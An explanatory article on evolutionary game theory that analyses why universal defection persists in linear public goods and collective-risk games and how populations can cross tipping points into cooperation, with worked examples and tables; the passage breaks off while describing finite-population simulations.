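# Universal defection in collective action problems: why it is stable and how a population can leave it

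## What universal defection is and what it means to leave it

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group gains if enough of them contribute to something shared, yet each person does better by not contributing. Game theorists call people who contribute cooperators and people who do not defectors. Universal defection is the state in which nobody in a population contributes. It can last indefinitely even though everyone would be better off if most people contributed.

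Such failures are common. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) lists the climate crisis, plastic in the oceans, dirty city air and shrinking groundwater, and says that more than half of open-source software groups never get past the first stage of their project. Most people cooperate to some degree when private and common interests conflict, so a population with no cooperation at all is an extreme case. It is still the right starting point, because a way out of it has to work without any existing cooperation.

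Suppose six households share a private gravel road that no council maintains. Each can put $100 into a repair fund or keep the money. Every $100 spent on repairs saves $300 worth of tyre wear and time, split equally among the six, so a household that pays $100 gets only $50 back from its own payment. If all six pay, each ends up $200 ahead. If five pay, the sixth gets $250 in benefits without paying. If each household considers only its own money, all six keep their $100 and the road falls apart.

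Climate change has the same free-rider problem on a larger scale, because a country that cuts emissions pays for the cut and the whole world shares the result. But the countries are trying to avert a loss more than to produce a benefit, and an insufficient effort may avert nothing, so modeling climate change requires a second game.

### The two games

In the linear public goods game, each of the N members of a group starts with an endowment b and either pays a cost c into a common pot or keeps it. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor m and shares it equally among all N members, whoever contributed. If k members of the group contribute, the payoffs are:

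- defector: b + mck/N
- cooperator: b + mck/N − c

The factor m lies between 1 and N. Because it is above 1, the group as a whole gains from every contribution. Because it is below N, the contributor gets back only mc/N, which is less than c. The road has N = 6, c = 100 and m = 3. "Linear" means that each contribution adds the same amount whether it is the first or the last. *Cooperation without punishment* (2023) describes the usual laboratory version, in which players choose anonymously, as a prisoner's dilemma for many players. (The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, and both would earn more if both cooperated.)

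The collective-risk game replaces the shared benefit with a shared danger. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018) gives the reason for the change: with a dangerous climate, players contribute to prevent a collective loss, and the danger goes away only if contributions reach a target. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, cut the game down to one yes-or-no choice. A group of N must contain at least M cooperators. If it does, everyone keeps what they have. If it does not, all members lose what they have left with probability r. With k cooperators in the group, the expected payoffs are:

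- target reached (k at least M): b for a defector, b − c for a cooperator
- target missed (k below M): (1 − r)b for a defector, (1 − r)b − c for a cooperator

The last formula is slightly simplified, since it uses a loss of b when a cooperator has only b − c left to lose. This keeps the algebra simple, because a cooperator then always earns exactly c less than a defector in the same group. Santos and Pacheco write the cost as a fraction of the endowment, which is equivalent when b = 1.

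Their main example has N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1. With b = 1 and a risk r of one half, one player's expected payoff depends on the other five like this:

| Cooperators among the other five | Player cooperates | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| exactly 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Contributing is the better choice only in the middle row, where the player is pivotal, meaning that this one contribution decides whether the group reaches its target. In the top row, the group misses the target even if the player contributes, so the contribution is wasted. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) treats this risk as basic to the game. In the bottom row, the others reach the target without the player. The linear game has no middle row, because a $100 contribution to the road returns $50 no matter how many neighbours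 pay.

### How a strategy spreads

The payoffs in one group don't determine what a whole population does over time, so evolutionary game theory adds a rule for how people change their behaviour. The theory began in biology, where strategies that earn more leave more offspring, but "evolution" can also mean people changing their habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a simple rule in which each player compares payoffs with someone chosen at random. If the other person earned more, the player copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag proved in 1998 that this rule produces the same equation biologists had been using for natural selection.

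That equation is the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, trace to a paper of 1978. A strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Write x for the share of cooperators, f_C for a cooperator's average payoff and f_D for a defector's. The population average is then x·f_C + (1 − x)·f_D. Subtracting it from f_C leaves (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and so

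dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The share of cooperators, x, changes at a rate equal to the share of cooperators available to copy, times the share of defectors who could copy them, times the payoff advantage of cooperators over defectors. When that advantage is negative, cooperators copy defectors instead. The first two factors are never negative, so the payoff gap alone determines the direction of change. Their product, x(1 − x), is 0.25 at x = 0.5 but 0.0099 at x = 0.01. With the same payoff gap, a population near universal defection therefore changes about 25 times more slowly than one split evenly, and it can take a long time for the change to become noticeable.

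The averages f_C and f_D themselves depend on x, because x determines what company a player is likely to keep. Suppose chance sorts a very large population into groups of N. The probability that exactly k of a player's N − 1 companions cooperate is

P(k) = C(N − 1, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(N − 1 − k)

where C(N − 1, k) counts the ways of choosing k people out of N − 1. To get f_D, take a defector's payoff in a group with k cooperators, weight it by P(k) and add up over all k. For f_C, do the same with a cooperator's payoff in a group with k + 1 cooperators, since the player is now one of them. When one person in ten cooperates and groups have six members, 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59, so a player meets no cooperator at all among the other five 59% of the time.

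Two of the equation's assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the population is infinitely large, so chance has no effect. In a small population, chance can push x against the payoffs. The second is that people change strategy only by copying others. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, stresses that imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. At x = 0 the right-hand side is zero whatever the payoffs are, even if the first contributor would earn far more than the defectors. Finding a population at universal defection is therefore weak evidence that anything holds it there. A better test is what happens after a few people try contributing.

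Instead of copying others, players might work out their best reply to the current population, which may be a strategy nobody is using. Sigmund notes that with only two strategies, this changes only the details. The direction of change still depends on which strategy has the higher payoff.

### Stable, in equilibrium, or just bad

The standard test for whether a few newcomers can get a foothold comes from a puzzle about animals. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, wanted to know why rivals of the same species so often fight by restrained rules, as when male snakes wrestle without using their fangs. Their answer used the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy: once most of a population uses it, no rare alternative does better. Formally, let w(S, T) be what a player using S earns against a player using T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if every rival strategy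 T falls under one of two conditions:

- w(T, S) < w(S, S)
- w(T, S) = w(S, S), but w(T, T) < w(S, T)

Usually the first condition is enough, because the newcomer, T, does worse against the established type, S, than S does against itself. The second condition covers ties. If T does equally well against S, its numbers can grow by chance until newcomers start to meet one another, and S must then do better against T than T does against itself. Sigmund points out that the definition has to be local for games in larger groups. For universal defection, this means f_D must exceed f_C whenever the share of cooperators is above zero but sufficiently small.

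Evolutionary stability requires more than a Nash equilibrium, which is a state in which no player can gain by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 2; any other combination gives each of them 1. A population in which everyone plays B is in Nash equilibrium, since a lone A-player still gets 1. But the A-player does no worse than the others, and once two A-players meet, they each get 2 and A takes over. If universal defection were only this kind of equilibrium, time and a little luck would be enough to end it. A strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who switches alone ends up worse off, is always evolutionarily stable.

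Universal defection can be bad for everyone and still be stable, because these are separate properties. In Sigmund's example, two strangers can each give the other $15 at a cost of $5. If both give, they gain $10 each, and if neither gives, they gain nothing. But a player who gives alone loses $5, so neither giving is a strict Nash equilibrium. We judge whether universal defection is bad by comparing it with another state of the whole population, while its stability depends on how two strategies compare within that one state. Someone who shows the households on the gravel road that they would all gain if everyone paid is right, but hasn't shown that any household would gain by paying alone. Sigmund adds that appeals to finer motives do not remove the dilemma if the payoffs already include everything the players care about, including concern for each other. That condition is hard to meet in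 a real case, so anyone estimating c for actual people should ask what they get out of contributing besides money.

### Basins and the tipping point

Evolutionary stability means only that a strategy can resist small numbers of newcomers. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that such a strategy can still give way to an alternative that arrives in large enough numbers, above what they call the invasion barrier. Maynard Smith (1974) had already remarked in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that a game may have several stable strategies, and that a population's initial composition then determines which one it reaches.

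With two strategies, a line can show every possible state of the population. At the left end, x = 0, nobody cooperates, and at the right end, x = 1, everybody does. The arrows show the direction in which the replicator equation moves the population. Filled dots mark stable rest points and open dots mark unstable ones.

```
x = 0  ●←←←←←←←○→→→→→→→→→→→→→●←←←←←←○  x = 1
```

The filled dot on the far left is universal defection. The first open dot is the tipping point, the unstable share of cooperators below which cooperation dies out and above which it grows. The next filled dot is a cooperative equilibrium, a stable state that includes cooperators, in this case alongside some defectors. The open dot on the far right is universal cooperation, which a few defectors can undo.

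A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. The basin of universal defection runs from 0% cooperators to the tipping point. If the tipping point is 30%, a population that starts with 25% cooperators falls back to none, while one that starts with 35% rises to the cooperative equilibrium, even though the two populations and their payoffs were similar at the start.

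The picture depends on the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the line for the prisoner's dilemma with a filled dot at universal defection, an open dot at universal cooperation and only leftward arrows between them, so the basin of universal defection is everything short of x = 1. Santos and Pacheco's collective-risk game can have four dots, depending on the cost, the risk and the target.

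A population has left universal defection when it reaches a state from which it does not return on its own. If a campaign raises contributions from nothing to 20% and they then fade, the population has moved but has stayed within the basin of attraction of universal defection.

### Three ways out

The first way is to make universal defection unstable, so that the arrow next to x = 0 points right. This requires changing the payoffs so that a rare cooperator earns more than the average defector. For example, a county with many gravel roads could refund $60 to any household that pays its $100. A lone payer would then get $50 of better road and $60 in cash, and end up $10 ahead. Nearly all defectors live on roads where nobody has paid, so they would gain nothing. The payer's five neighbours would do best, gaining $50 each for free, but they are too few to shift the average. This approach needs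 no coordination or trust, because the first household gains whether or not a second one follows. Cooperation then spreads as other households copy the payers.

The second is to leave universal defection stable but move the tipping point closer to it, for instance by making contributions cheaper. If the tipping point falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in a population of a thousand, escape takes a little over 100 cooperators instead of a little over 300. This is much easier, but it is still a coordination problem, because the first few dozen cooperators know they will lose money unless enough others join them.

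Another way is to leave the payoff line as it is and move the population past the tipping point. Enough people have to start cooperating at about the same time, or someone has to cover the early cooperators' losses until the share of cooperators is high enough for the payoffs to favor cooperation. This requires the most coordination, but only for a while.

A fine, a reward or a change in the shared resource alters the payoffs. Depending on its size, it either removes the stable equilibrium at x = 0, where everyone defects, or only shifts the unstable one. A coalition that agrees to start cooperating together raises x, the share of cooperators, directly. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), escape from universal defection depends on the initial share of cooperators and on the cost and risk, which shape the dynamics.

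The second and third ways presuppose a tipping point. If every arrow points left, meaning that the share of contributors falls from any starting level, there is no threshold to lower or cross. Even if a campaign gets half the population contributing, the share slowly falls back to zero.

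## Testing whether universal defection is stable

Whether a few volunteers can end universal defection depends on whether it is stable. We can test this by adding one cooperator to a large population of defectors and comparing their earnings. Universal defection is stable if the cooperator earns less and unstable if the cooperator earns more. A tie requires further analysis.

As with the refund for road payments, the cooperator's own neighbours are the wrong comparison, because nearly all defectors in a large population are in groups without any cooperator. What those defectors earn is also what the cooperator would have earned by defecting. So the test comes down to something one could ask an actual person: would the first contributor have been better off keeping the money? (If the whole population is one small group, this shortcut can mislead, because the only people left to copy are the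 contributor's own free-riding neighbours.)

### The linear game

In a laboratory version of the linear public goods game with N = 6 and m = 3, each player starts with 10 tokens and contributes all or none of them. If one player contributes, the organiser triples the 10 tokens to 30 and gives each of the six players 5. The contributor then has 5 tokens, a loss of 5, and the other five players have 15 each. Players in groups where everyone defects still have 10.

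To see whether company would help, suppose k of the other players contribute. Then a player earns

- by cooperating: b + mc(k + 1)/N − c
- by defecting: b + mck/N

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves mc/N − c. The number k has cancelled out, so the difference is the same in every possible group, and averaging over groups does not change it:

f_C − f_D = c(m/N − 1)

The difference in payoff between contributing and not contributing does not depend on x, the share of cooperators. In the laboratory example, when the other five players all contribute, a player ends up with 30 tokens by contributing and 35 by not contributing, so the difference is still 5.

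Whenever m is below N, the difference is negative at every x, so the share of cooperators falls from any starting point below x = 1. Universal defection is therefore the only stable state, and there is no tipping point. Raising m from 3 to 5.9 would cut the contributor's loss from 5 tokens to about 0.17, which would slow the decline a lot but not reverse it. The replicator equation also implies that the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time, so cooperators take as long to fall from half the population to 1 in 100 as from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

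Groups often differ in size, and then the average of 1/N replaces 1/N in the stability condition. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) analyzed a population that plays some games in pairs and some in threes. When half the games are of each kind, universal defection becomes unstable once m exceeds 2.4, slightly below the average group size of 2.5.

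### The collective-risk game

In the collective-risk game, contributing can raise a player's expected payoff only when the player is pivotal, meaning that exactly M − 1 of the others cooperate. Contributing then changes that payoff from (1 − r)b to b − c, a gain of rb − c.

So a contributor pays c in every case and gets rb in return only when pivotal. On average,

f_C − f_D = P(M − 1) · rb − c

where P(M − 1) = C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − M) is the chance of being pivotal.

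If M is above 1, the factor x^(M − 1) is zero at x = 0, so the first cooperator has no chance of being pivotal and the payoff difference is −c. This result doesn't depend on r or b. Even if the catastrophe were certain and the endowment were a million times the cost, a lone cooperator in a group that needs three would lose c. Convincing everyone that the danger is real can shrink the basin of attraction of universal defection, but it can't make the state unstable.

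The chance of being pivotal stays small while cooperators are rare. In groups of six with 1% cooperators, it is 4.8% if the target is two cooperators, about 0.1% if it is three, and about 0.001% if it is four. In Santos and Pacheco's example, with c = 0.1, b = 1 and a risk of one half, a contribution breaks even when the chance of being pivotal is 20%.

Universal defection can remain stable even if the danger grows as people defect. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, both the risk and the cost of cooperating rise when cooperators are scarce, and universal defection at maximum risk and maximum cost is stable for all parameter values. This is because the formula multiplies the higher risk by a chance of zero, while the cost remains.

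### Ties, and groups of more than two

Maynard Smith and Price's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy compares two players at a time, but a larger group may include more than one newcomer. *Multi-player matrix games* (Broom, Cannings and Vickers, 1997) extended the definition to larger groups. The extended definition first compares how well the established and new strategies do when everyone else in the group uses the established one. If they do equally well, it compares them again with one newcomer among the others, then with two, and so on until one strategy does better. The established strategy is stable against the new one if it is the one that does better.

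For cooperation and defection, *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) turns this into a rule that can be applied by inspection. The rule uses a list of the gains from cooperating instead of defecting when 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 of the other group members cooperate. Universal defection is stable exactly when the first nonzero number on the list is negative. The four games below have groups of six. The linear game is in tokens, and the collective-risk games use b = 1, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

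| Other cooperators in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear game, m = 3 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Collective-risk game, M = 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Collective-risk game, M = 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Collective-risk game, M = 3, with refunds | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Universal defection is stable if the first column shows a loss, however large the gains further along the row. The average advantage of cooperators is the sum of the entries in the row, each weighted by the probability P(k) of meeting that many other cooperators. When x is small, P(0) is close to 1, so the loss in the first column outweighs the gains. Suppose a lone cooperator loses 5 tokens and any cooperator with company gains 100. In groups of six, cooperators would do worse on average than defectors until they made up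 almost 1% of the population. Universal defection would therefore be stable, but a population could leave it fairly easily because so few cooperators would be needed.

The test for people who always contribute also covers people who contribute only some of the time. Someone who contributes one time in ten loses, on average, a tenth as much as someone who always contributes, which is still a loss.

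The last row of the table is a real tie. The organiser returns every contribution if the group misses its target, as crowdfunding sites that refund pledges do, so one or two cooperators lose nothing. The first nonzero number is +0.4, so universal defection is unstable. Peña and colleagues use the same rule to recover a result from economics, that a threshold game with refunds and a target short of the whole group has a single stable state in which some people contribute and some don't. The push away from universal defection is very weak, though. With 1% cooperators, their average advantage is about 0.0004, because it comes entirely from the one time in a thousand when a contributor is pivotal. Refunds make it safe to contribute, but contributing brings little gain until enough other people do it too.

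Universal cooperation is stable when the last nonzero number in the same list is positive. Of the four games, only the one where all six must contribute meets this condition. Peña and colleagues also prove that the number of rest points between x = 0 and x = 1 can't exceed the number of sign changes in the list. The linear game has no sign changes, so it has no rest points between the two ends. With M = 6 the list changes sign once, which guarantees exactly one tipping point. With M = 3 it changes sign twice, and the game may have both a tipping point and a cooperative equilibrium, or neither.

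Intuitions from two-player games can mislead when applied to larger groups. In a two-player game, if universal defection is stable, no mixture of cooperators and defectors can be. Broom and colleagues show that with three or more players, both can be stable in the same game. A lone cooperator can do worse than the defectors, but a mixture with more cooperators can still be stable.

### When the same two people meet again

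So far each game has been a single encounter. Repetition is the most familiar reason to expect more cooperation, since people who will meet again can return or withhold favours, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in 1981. The best-known strategy in this literature, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

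Sigmund's two strangers, who can each give the other $15 at a cost of $5, now play T rounds. A tit-for-tat player among people who always defect gives once, loses $5, gets nothing back and stops giving. The defectors earn nothing from one another, which is still $5 more than the tit-for-tat player earns. The number of rounds doesn't matter, because no one gives after the first.

Repetition shrinks the basin of attraction of universal defection but doesn't remove it, because reciprocators do better than defectors only when enough of them can meet. Two reciprocators earn $10 each per round. If a share x of the population plays tit for tat and each game lasts T rounds, tit for tat earns an average of 10T·x − 5(1 − x), against 15x for a defector, who exploits each reciprocator only in the first round. Tit for tat does better when x is above 1/(2(T − 1)), which is 5.6% for ten rounds and 0.5%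 for a hundred. The threshold would be lower still if reciprocators met one another more often than by chance.

Strictly speaking, though, always defecting is not evolutionarily stable in the repeated game. A wary reciprocator defects in the first round and then copies the other player, so wary reciprocators always defect against each other and against people who always defect. Every pairing therefore gives the same payoffs. Broom and Rychtář (2016), in *Nonlinear and multiplayer evolutionary games*, explain that in such a case chance alone decides whether a new strategy becomes more or less common.

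Suppose a few patient cooperators now enter the population, who keep giving until the other player has defected twice in a row. Over ten rounds, a patient cooperator earns $85 against a wary reciprocator, who earns $105. An unconditional defector who meets a patient cooperator gets $15 in each of the first two rounds and then nothing, for a total of $30. If enough wary reciprocators have drifted in, the patient cooperators earn more than the defectors, and cooperation spreads.

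Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that other strategies can invade any pure strategy. They were challenging Axelrod's conclusion that reciprocity is stable, but their result also applies to constant defection.

The result depends on players never making mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) proves that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a fixed strategy can again be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Unconditional defection meets this condition, and so does a modified tit for tat. Mistakes reveal the difference between an unconditional defector and a wary reciprocator. Sooner or later an unconditional defector gives by accident. A wary reciprocator repays the gift at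 a cost of $5 and gets nothing in return, while another unconditional defector would have kept the $15.

In practice, constant defection is stable if errors are common enough to eliminate hidden reciprocators. If errors are rare, a population in which nobody contributes may include quite a few people who would contribute if someone else did so first, and observers could not tell them apart from unconditional defectors.

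Longer, more elaborate plans help in a similar way to more rounds. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies pairs who follow a planned sequence of moves and start over whenever their moves differ. A pair can protect cooperation by defecting for a while first, so that anyone who cheats has to go through the bad period again. Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every sequence length, but it can need a large majority to do better than a plan that leads to cooperation. In one example, the payoffs are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and players care about the future almost as much as the present. With ten-move sequences, constant defectors do better than players who defect nine times and then cooperate only if the defectors outnumber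 those players by more than 16 to 1. With three-move sequences, the figure is 2 to 1.

### Reciprocity in larger groups

In a pair, a reciprocator can stop cooperating with a cheat without hurting anyone else. In a group of six, a reciprocator who stops contributing because of one free rider also punishes the other four members, while one who keeps contributing leaves the free rider unpunished. A reciprocator in a group therefore needs a rule for how much free riding to tolerate. In *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) use a simple rule in which a reciprocator contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least a set number of group members, H, contributed in the previous round.

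Apply the rule to the laboratory game with 10 tokens per round, ten rounds and H = 3. A reciprocator's gain over a constant defector, with 0 to 5 other reciprocators in the group, is

−5, −5, +40, −50, −50, −50

The gain from reciprocating instead of defecting has the same pattern of signs as in the collective-risk game with M = 3. A lone reciprocator loses 5 tokens in the first round, as in the one-shot game, and then stops contributing. Only the third reciprocator gains, by keeping the group's cooperation going. A fourth would earn more by free riding for ten rounds. Setting H = 6 removes this incentive to free ride and makes universal reciprocity stable, but a single defector then ends cooperation in a group.

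Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that reciprocity is a poor explanation for cooperation in large groups. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce if we assume that groups form at random, m is still 3, and a tenth of the population are reciprocators, who keep contributing as long as half the group does.

| Group size | Chance that a reciprocator is pivotal | Rounds before reciprocators earn more than defectors |
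|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.7% | about 230 |
| 40 | about 1 in 1.2 billion | almost 3 billion |

Four people could plausibly get there. Forty could not, even if they met daily since the start of the Stone Age.

Boyd and colleagues think the 1988 model was somewhat too pessimistic because it made unrealistic assumptions about how relatives end up in the same group. Their model allows for family ties within hunter-gatherer bands, so a reciprocator is slightly more likely than average to be grouped with other reciprocators. Even so, they find that reciprocity spreads from rarity only in small groups with relatedness at the high end of the estimates. In bands of ten with H = 3, a modest number of rounds is enough if relatedness is not too low, but bands of forty with H = 10 need a very large number when relatedness is low. Where tolerant reciprocators do spread, they end up as a minority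 among defectors. Stricter reciprocators, who require most of the band to contribute, are very unlikely to spread.

### Where universal defection is unstable

The first cooperator sometimes gains by contributing, most simply in a linear game with m above N. If m = 7 in a group of six, a contribution of 10 tokens returns 11.67 to the contributor. The gain is positive at every x, so universal cooperation is the only stable state and there isn't really a collective action problem. Under pure imitation, universal defection could still last, but only because there are no cooperators to imitate.

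In the collective-risk game, the exception is M = 1, where one cooperator is enough to save the group. Peña and colleagues note that such games sometimes go by the name of volunteer's dilemma. Someone has to call the fire brigade, and everyone would rather it were someone else. At x = 0 the chance of being pivotal is now 1, so the first cooperator gains rb − c, and universal defection is unstable if rb is above c. (If the two are equal, the first cooperator breaks even, a second one in the same group wastes c, and universal defection is stable after all.)

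Universal cooperation is unstable too, since each group needs only one volunteer. The population settles where a player's chance of being pivotal, (1 − x)^(N − 1), equals c/(rb). With N = 6 and Santos and Pacheco's values for the other parameters, this happens at 27.5% cooperators. About 14% of groups still have no volunteer and risk the disaster, but the average payoff rises from 0.5 under universal defection to 0.9.

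Non-linear returns are where the test is easiest to get wrong. In many shared projects the first contribution does more good than the tenth, or less. Llabrés and colleagues model this by making each extra contribution worth δ times as much as the one before. If m now stands for the multiplier on the first contribution, the difference in payoffs becomes

f_C − f_D = c[(m/N)(1 + (δ − 1)x)^(N − 1) − 1]

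At x = 0 this is c(m/N − 1), as in the linear game, whatever the value of δ. The curvature matters once some of the population cooperates. If returns diminish, and the first contribution returns more than c to its contributor but the last returns less, the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. If returns grow, and the first contribution returns less than c but the last returns more, universal defection and universal cooperation are both stable, with a tipping point between them. *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models groups that face growing returns on some occasions and diminishing returns on others. With m below N and the mix of occasions fixed, universal defection was always stable, either alone or alongside universal cooperation.

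Suppose the six households on the gravel road begin with the worst pothole. The first $100 saves the road's users $750 in total, and each further $100 saves 20% less than the one before. The first household to pay gets back a sixth of the $750, or $125, for its $100, so universal defection is unstable. In a large population of such roads, about 22% of households would end up paying. Using only the average return would lead to the wrong conclusion that no household has reason to go first, because if all six pay, they save about $2,770 for their $600, a multiplier of 4.6, which is below six.

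When returns grow, the average multiplier leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose the first $100 saves $300 and each further payment saves 20% more than the one before. The average multiplier with everyone paying is then 5.0, which looks better than the pothole road. But the first payer gets only $50 back, so universal defection is stable, and contributions grow on their own only if more than 74% of households are already paying.

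## Finding the tipping point in a collective-risk game

Knowing that universal defection is stable leaves open how many cooperators it would take to escape it. In the collective-risk game, the formula from the stability test also answers this question. Contributing pays on average when the chance of being pivotal, times the rb that a pivotal contribution saves, is above the cost c. The share of cooperators stops changing where the two are equal:

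C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − M) · rb = c

When M is above 1, the smallest x that solves this equation is the tipping point. The next solution, if there is one, is the cooperative equilibrium.

### A worked example

Suppose groups of six need three cooperators, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. A player is pivotal when exactly two of the other five cooperate, which has probability C(5, 2)x²(1 − x)³ = 10x²(1 − x)³.

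| Share of cooperators | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being pivotal | 7% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 31% | 23% | 13% | 5% |

The chance is low when cooperators are either rare or common. Santos and Pacheco proved that this curve always has a single peak, at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0.4 here. If c/(rb) is below the peak's height, the equation has one solution on each side of the peak. If it is above that height, the equation has no solution.

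If the catastrophe is certain when the group fails (r = 1), a contributor breaks even when the chance of being pivotal is 10%. This happens at two shares of contributors, one between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other between 0.7 and 0.8. Repeatedly halving each interval approximates these shares. At the midpoint of the first interval, 0.15, the chance is 14%, which is too high, so the tipping point lies between 0.1 and 0.15. A few more halvings give about 0.12.

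| Risk r | Tipping point | Groups reaching the target there | Cooperative equilibrium | Groups reaching the target there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 3% | 0.74 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 9% | 0.63 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.46 | 58% |
| below 0.29 | none | – | none | – |

As the risk falls, the two solutions move toward each other. They meet at x = 0.4 when r is about 0.29. At lower risks, the population moves to universal defection from any starting point except universal cooperation.

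A saddle-node bifurcation is the sudden appearance of such a pair of equilibria, one stable and one unstable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, found one in a game where a group needs a minimum number of members to run a protective system, such as a cross-border epidemic surveillance network. A lone protector can't switch the system on, so making it more effective doesn't help them. But once the system is effective enough, a stable mixture of protectors and defectors appears, and a population can reach it by starting with enough protectors.

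As the third column of the table shows, at a risk of one half, contributing becomes worthwhile when 91% of groups are still failing. At that point a contributor's own group reaches its target about 25.5% of the time and a defector's about 5.5%. The difference of 20 percentage points, multiplied by the 0.5 at stake, equals the 0.1 cost of contributing. Anyone who waits for most groups to succeed before deciding that a campaign is working will therefore wait too long, and may end support for early contributors just before they stop needing it.

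### Only the ratio matters

The solutions depend on c, r and b only through the ratio c/(rb), so halving the cost of contributing moves the tipping point as far as doubling the risk or doubling what people stand to lose. The speed of change also depends on the size of the payoff gaps. With c = 0.05 and r = 0.5, every gap is half as large as with c = 0.1 and r = 1, so the population takes twice as long to make the same change. The risk r is the one people actually face if they imitate each other, but the one they believe they face if they calculate in advance.

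Lowering c/(rb) has diminishing returns. When x is small, (1 − x)^(N − M) is close to 1, so the tipping point is roughly the (M − 1)th root of a multiple of c/(rb). For M = 3 and a risk of one half, cutting the cost from 0.1 to 0.025 lowers the tipping point from 0.20 to 0.08. Cutting the cost to a quarter again, to 0.00625, lowers the tipping point only to about 0.04. It reaches zero only if contributing is free.

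### Stricter targets and larger groups

A higher target M moves both solutions to the right. Here are the results for groups of six at c/(rb) = 0.2, which is the case of a risk of one half above:

| Cooperators needed | Tipping point | Cooperative equilibrium | Groups reaching the target at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 91% |
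| 5 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 97% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 1 | 100% |

A stricter target makes cooperation harder to start but more widespread once it has started. If a population is already cooperating, requiring five cooperators in a group of six is better than requiring two. But to leave universal defection, a population must reach 5% cooperators if each group needs two, and 54% if each group needs five.

The effect of group size depends on whether the target grows with the group. For emissions, Santos and Pacheco think it likely that larger groups need more cooperators. If half of each group must cooperate, and b and c stay at 1 and 0.1, the results are:

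| Group size | Lowest risk at which cooperation can last | Tipping point at r = 0.5 | Cooperative equilibrium at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 24 | 0.61 | none | none |
| 48 | 0.86 | none | none |

In a large group, the others are unlikely to be exactly one contribution short of the target, so one player's contribution rarely decides whether the group reaches it. In groups of more than about 65, cooperation can't last even if missing the target makes catastrophe certain.

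If the target stays at two cooperators regardless of group size, larger groups have a lower tipping point. At a risk of one half, it is about 0.5% cooperators in groups of 48, against 8% in groups of four. But at the cooperative equilibrium, only about 5% of people in the groups of 48 cooperate, and about a quarter of those groups still fail, against 9% of the groups of four. Santos and Pacheco conclude that cooperation does best in small groups whether or not the target is fixed, so they favor many local agreements over one global one. With a fixed target, though, small groups sustain more cooperation but make it harder to start.

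These results come from a model in which all groups are the same size and everyone plays equally often. Santos and Pacheco also simulated a network in which a few players belong to many groups and most belong to few, as some countries are party to many more agreements than others. With a fixed target and high risk, the network raised the cooperative equilibrium and slightly lowered the tipping point. Large groups meet a fixed target easily, so cooperators at their centre earn high payoffs, and members of small groups copy them.

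### When luck can cross the barrier

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, which never crosses its tipping point by chance. Santos and Pacheco repeated the analysis for 50 people. People still compare payoffs and copy one another, but the copying is noisy, so they sometimes switch to a strategy that earns less. One time in a hundred, a person switches strategy at random instead of copying.

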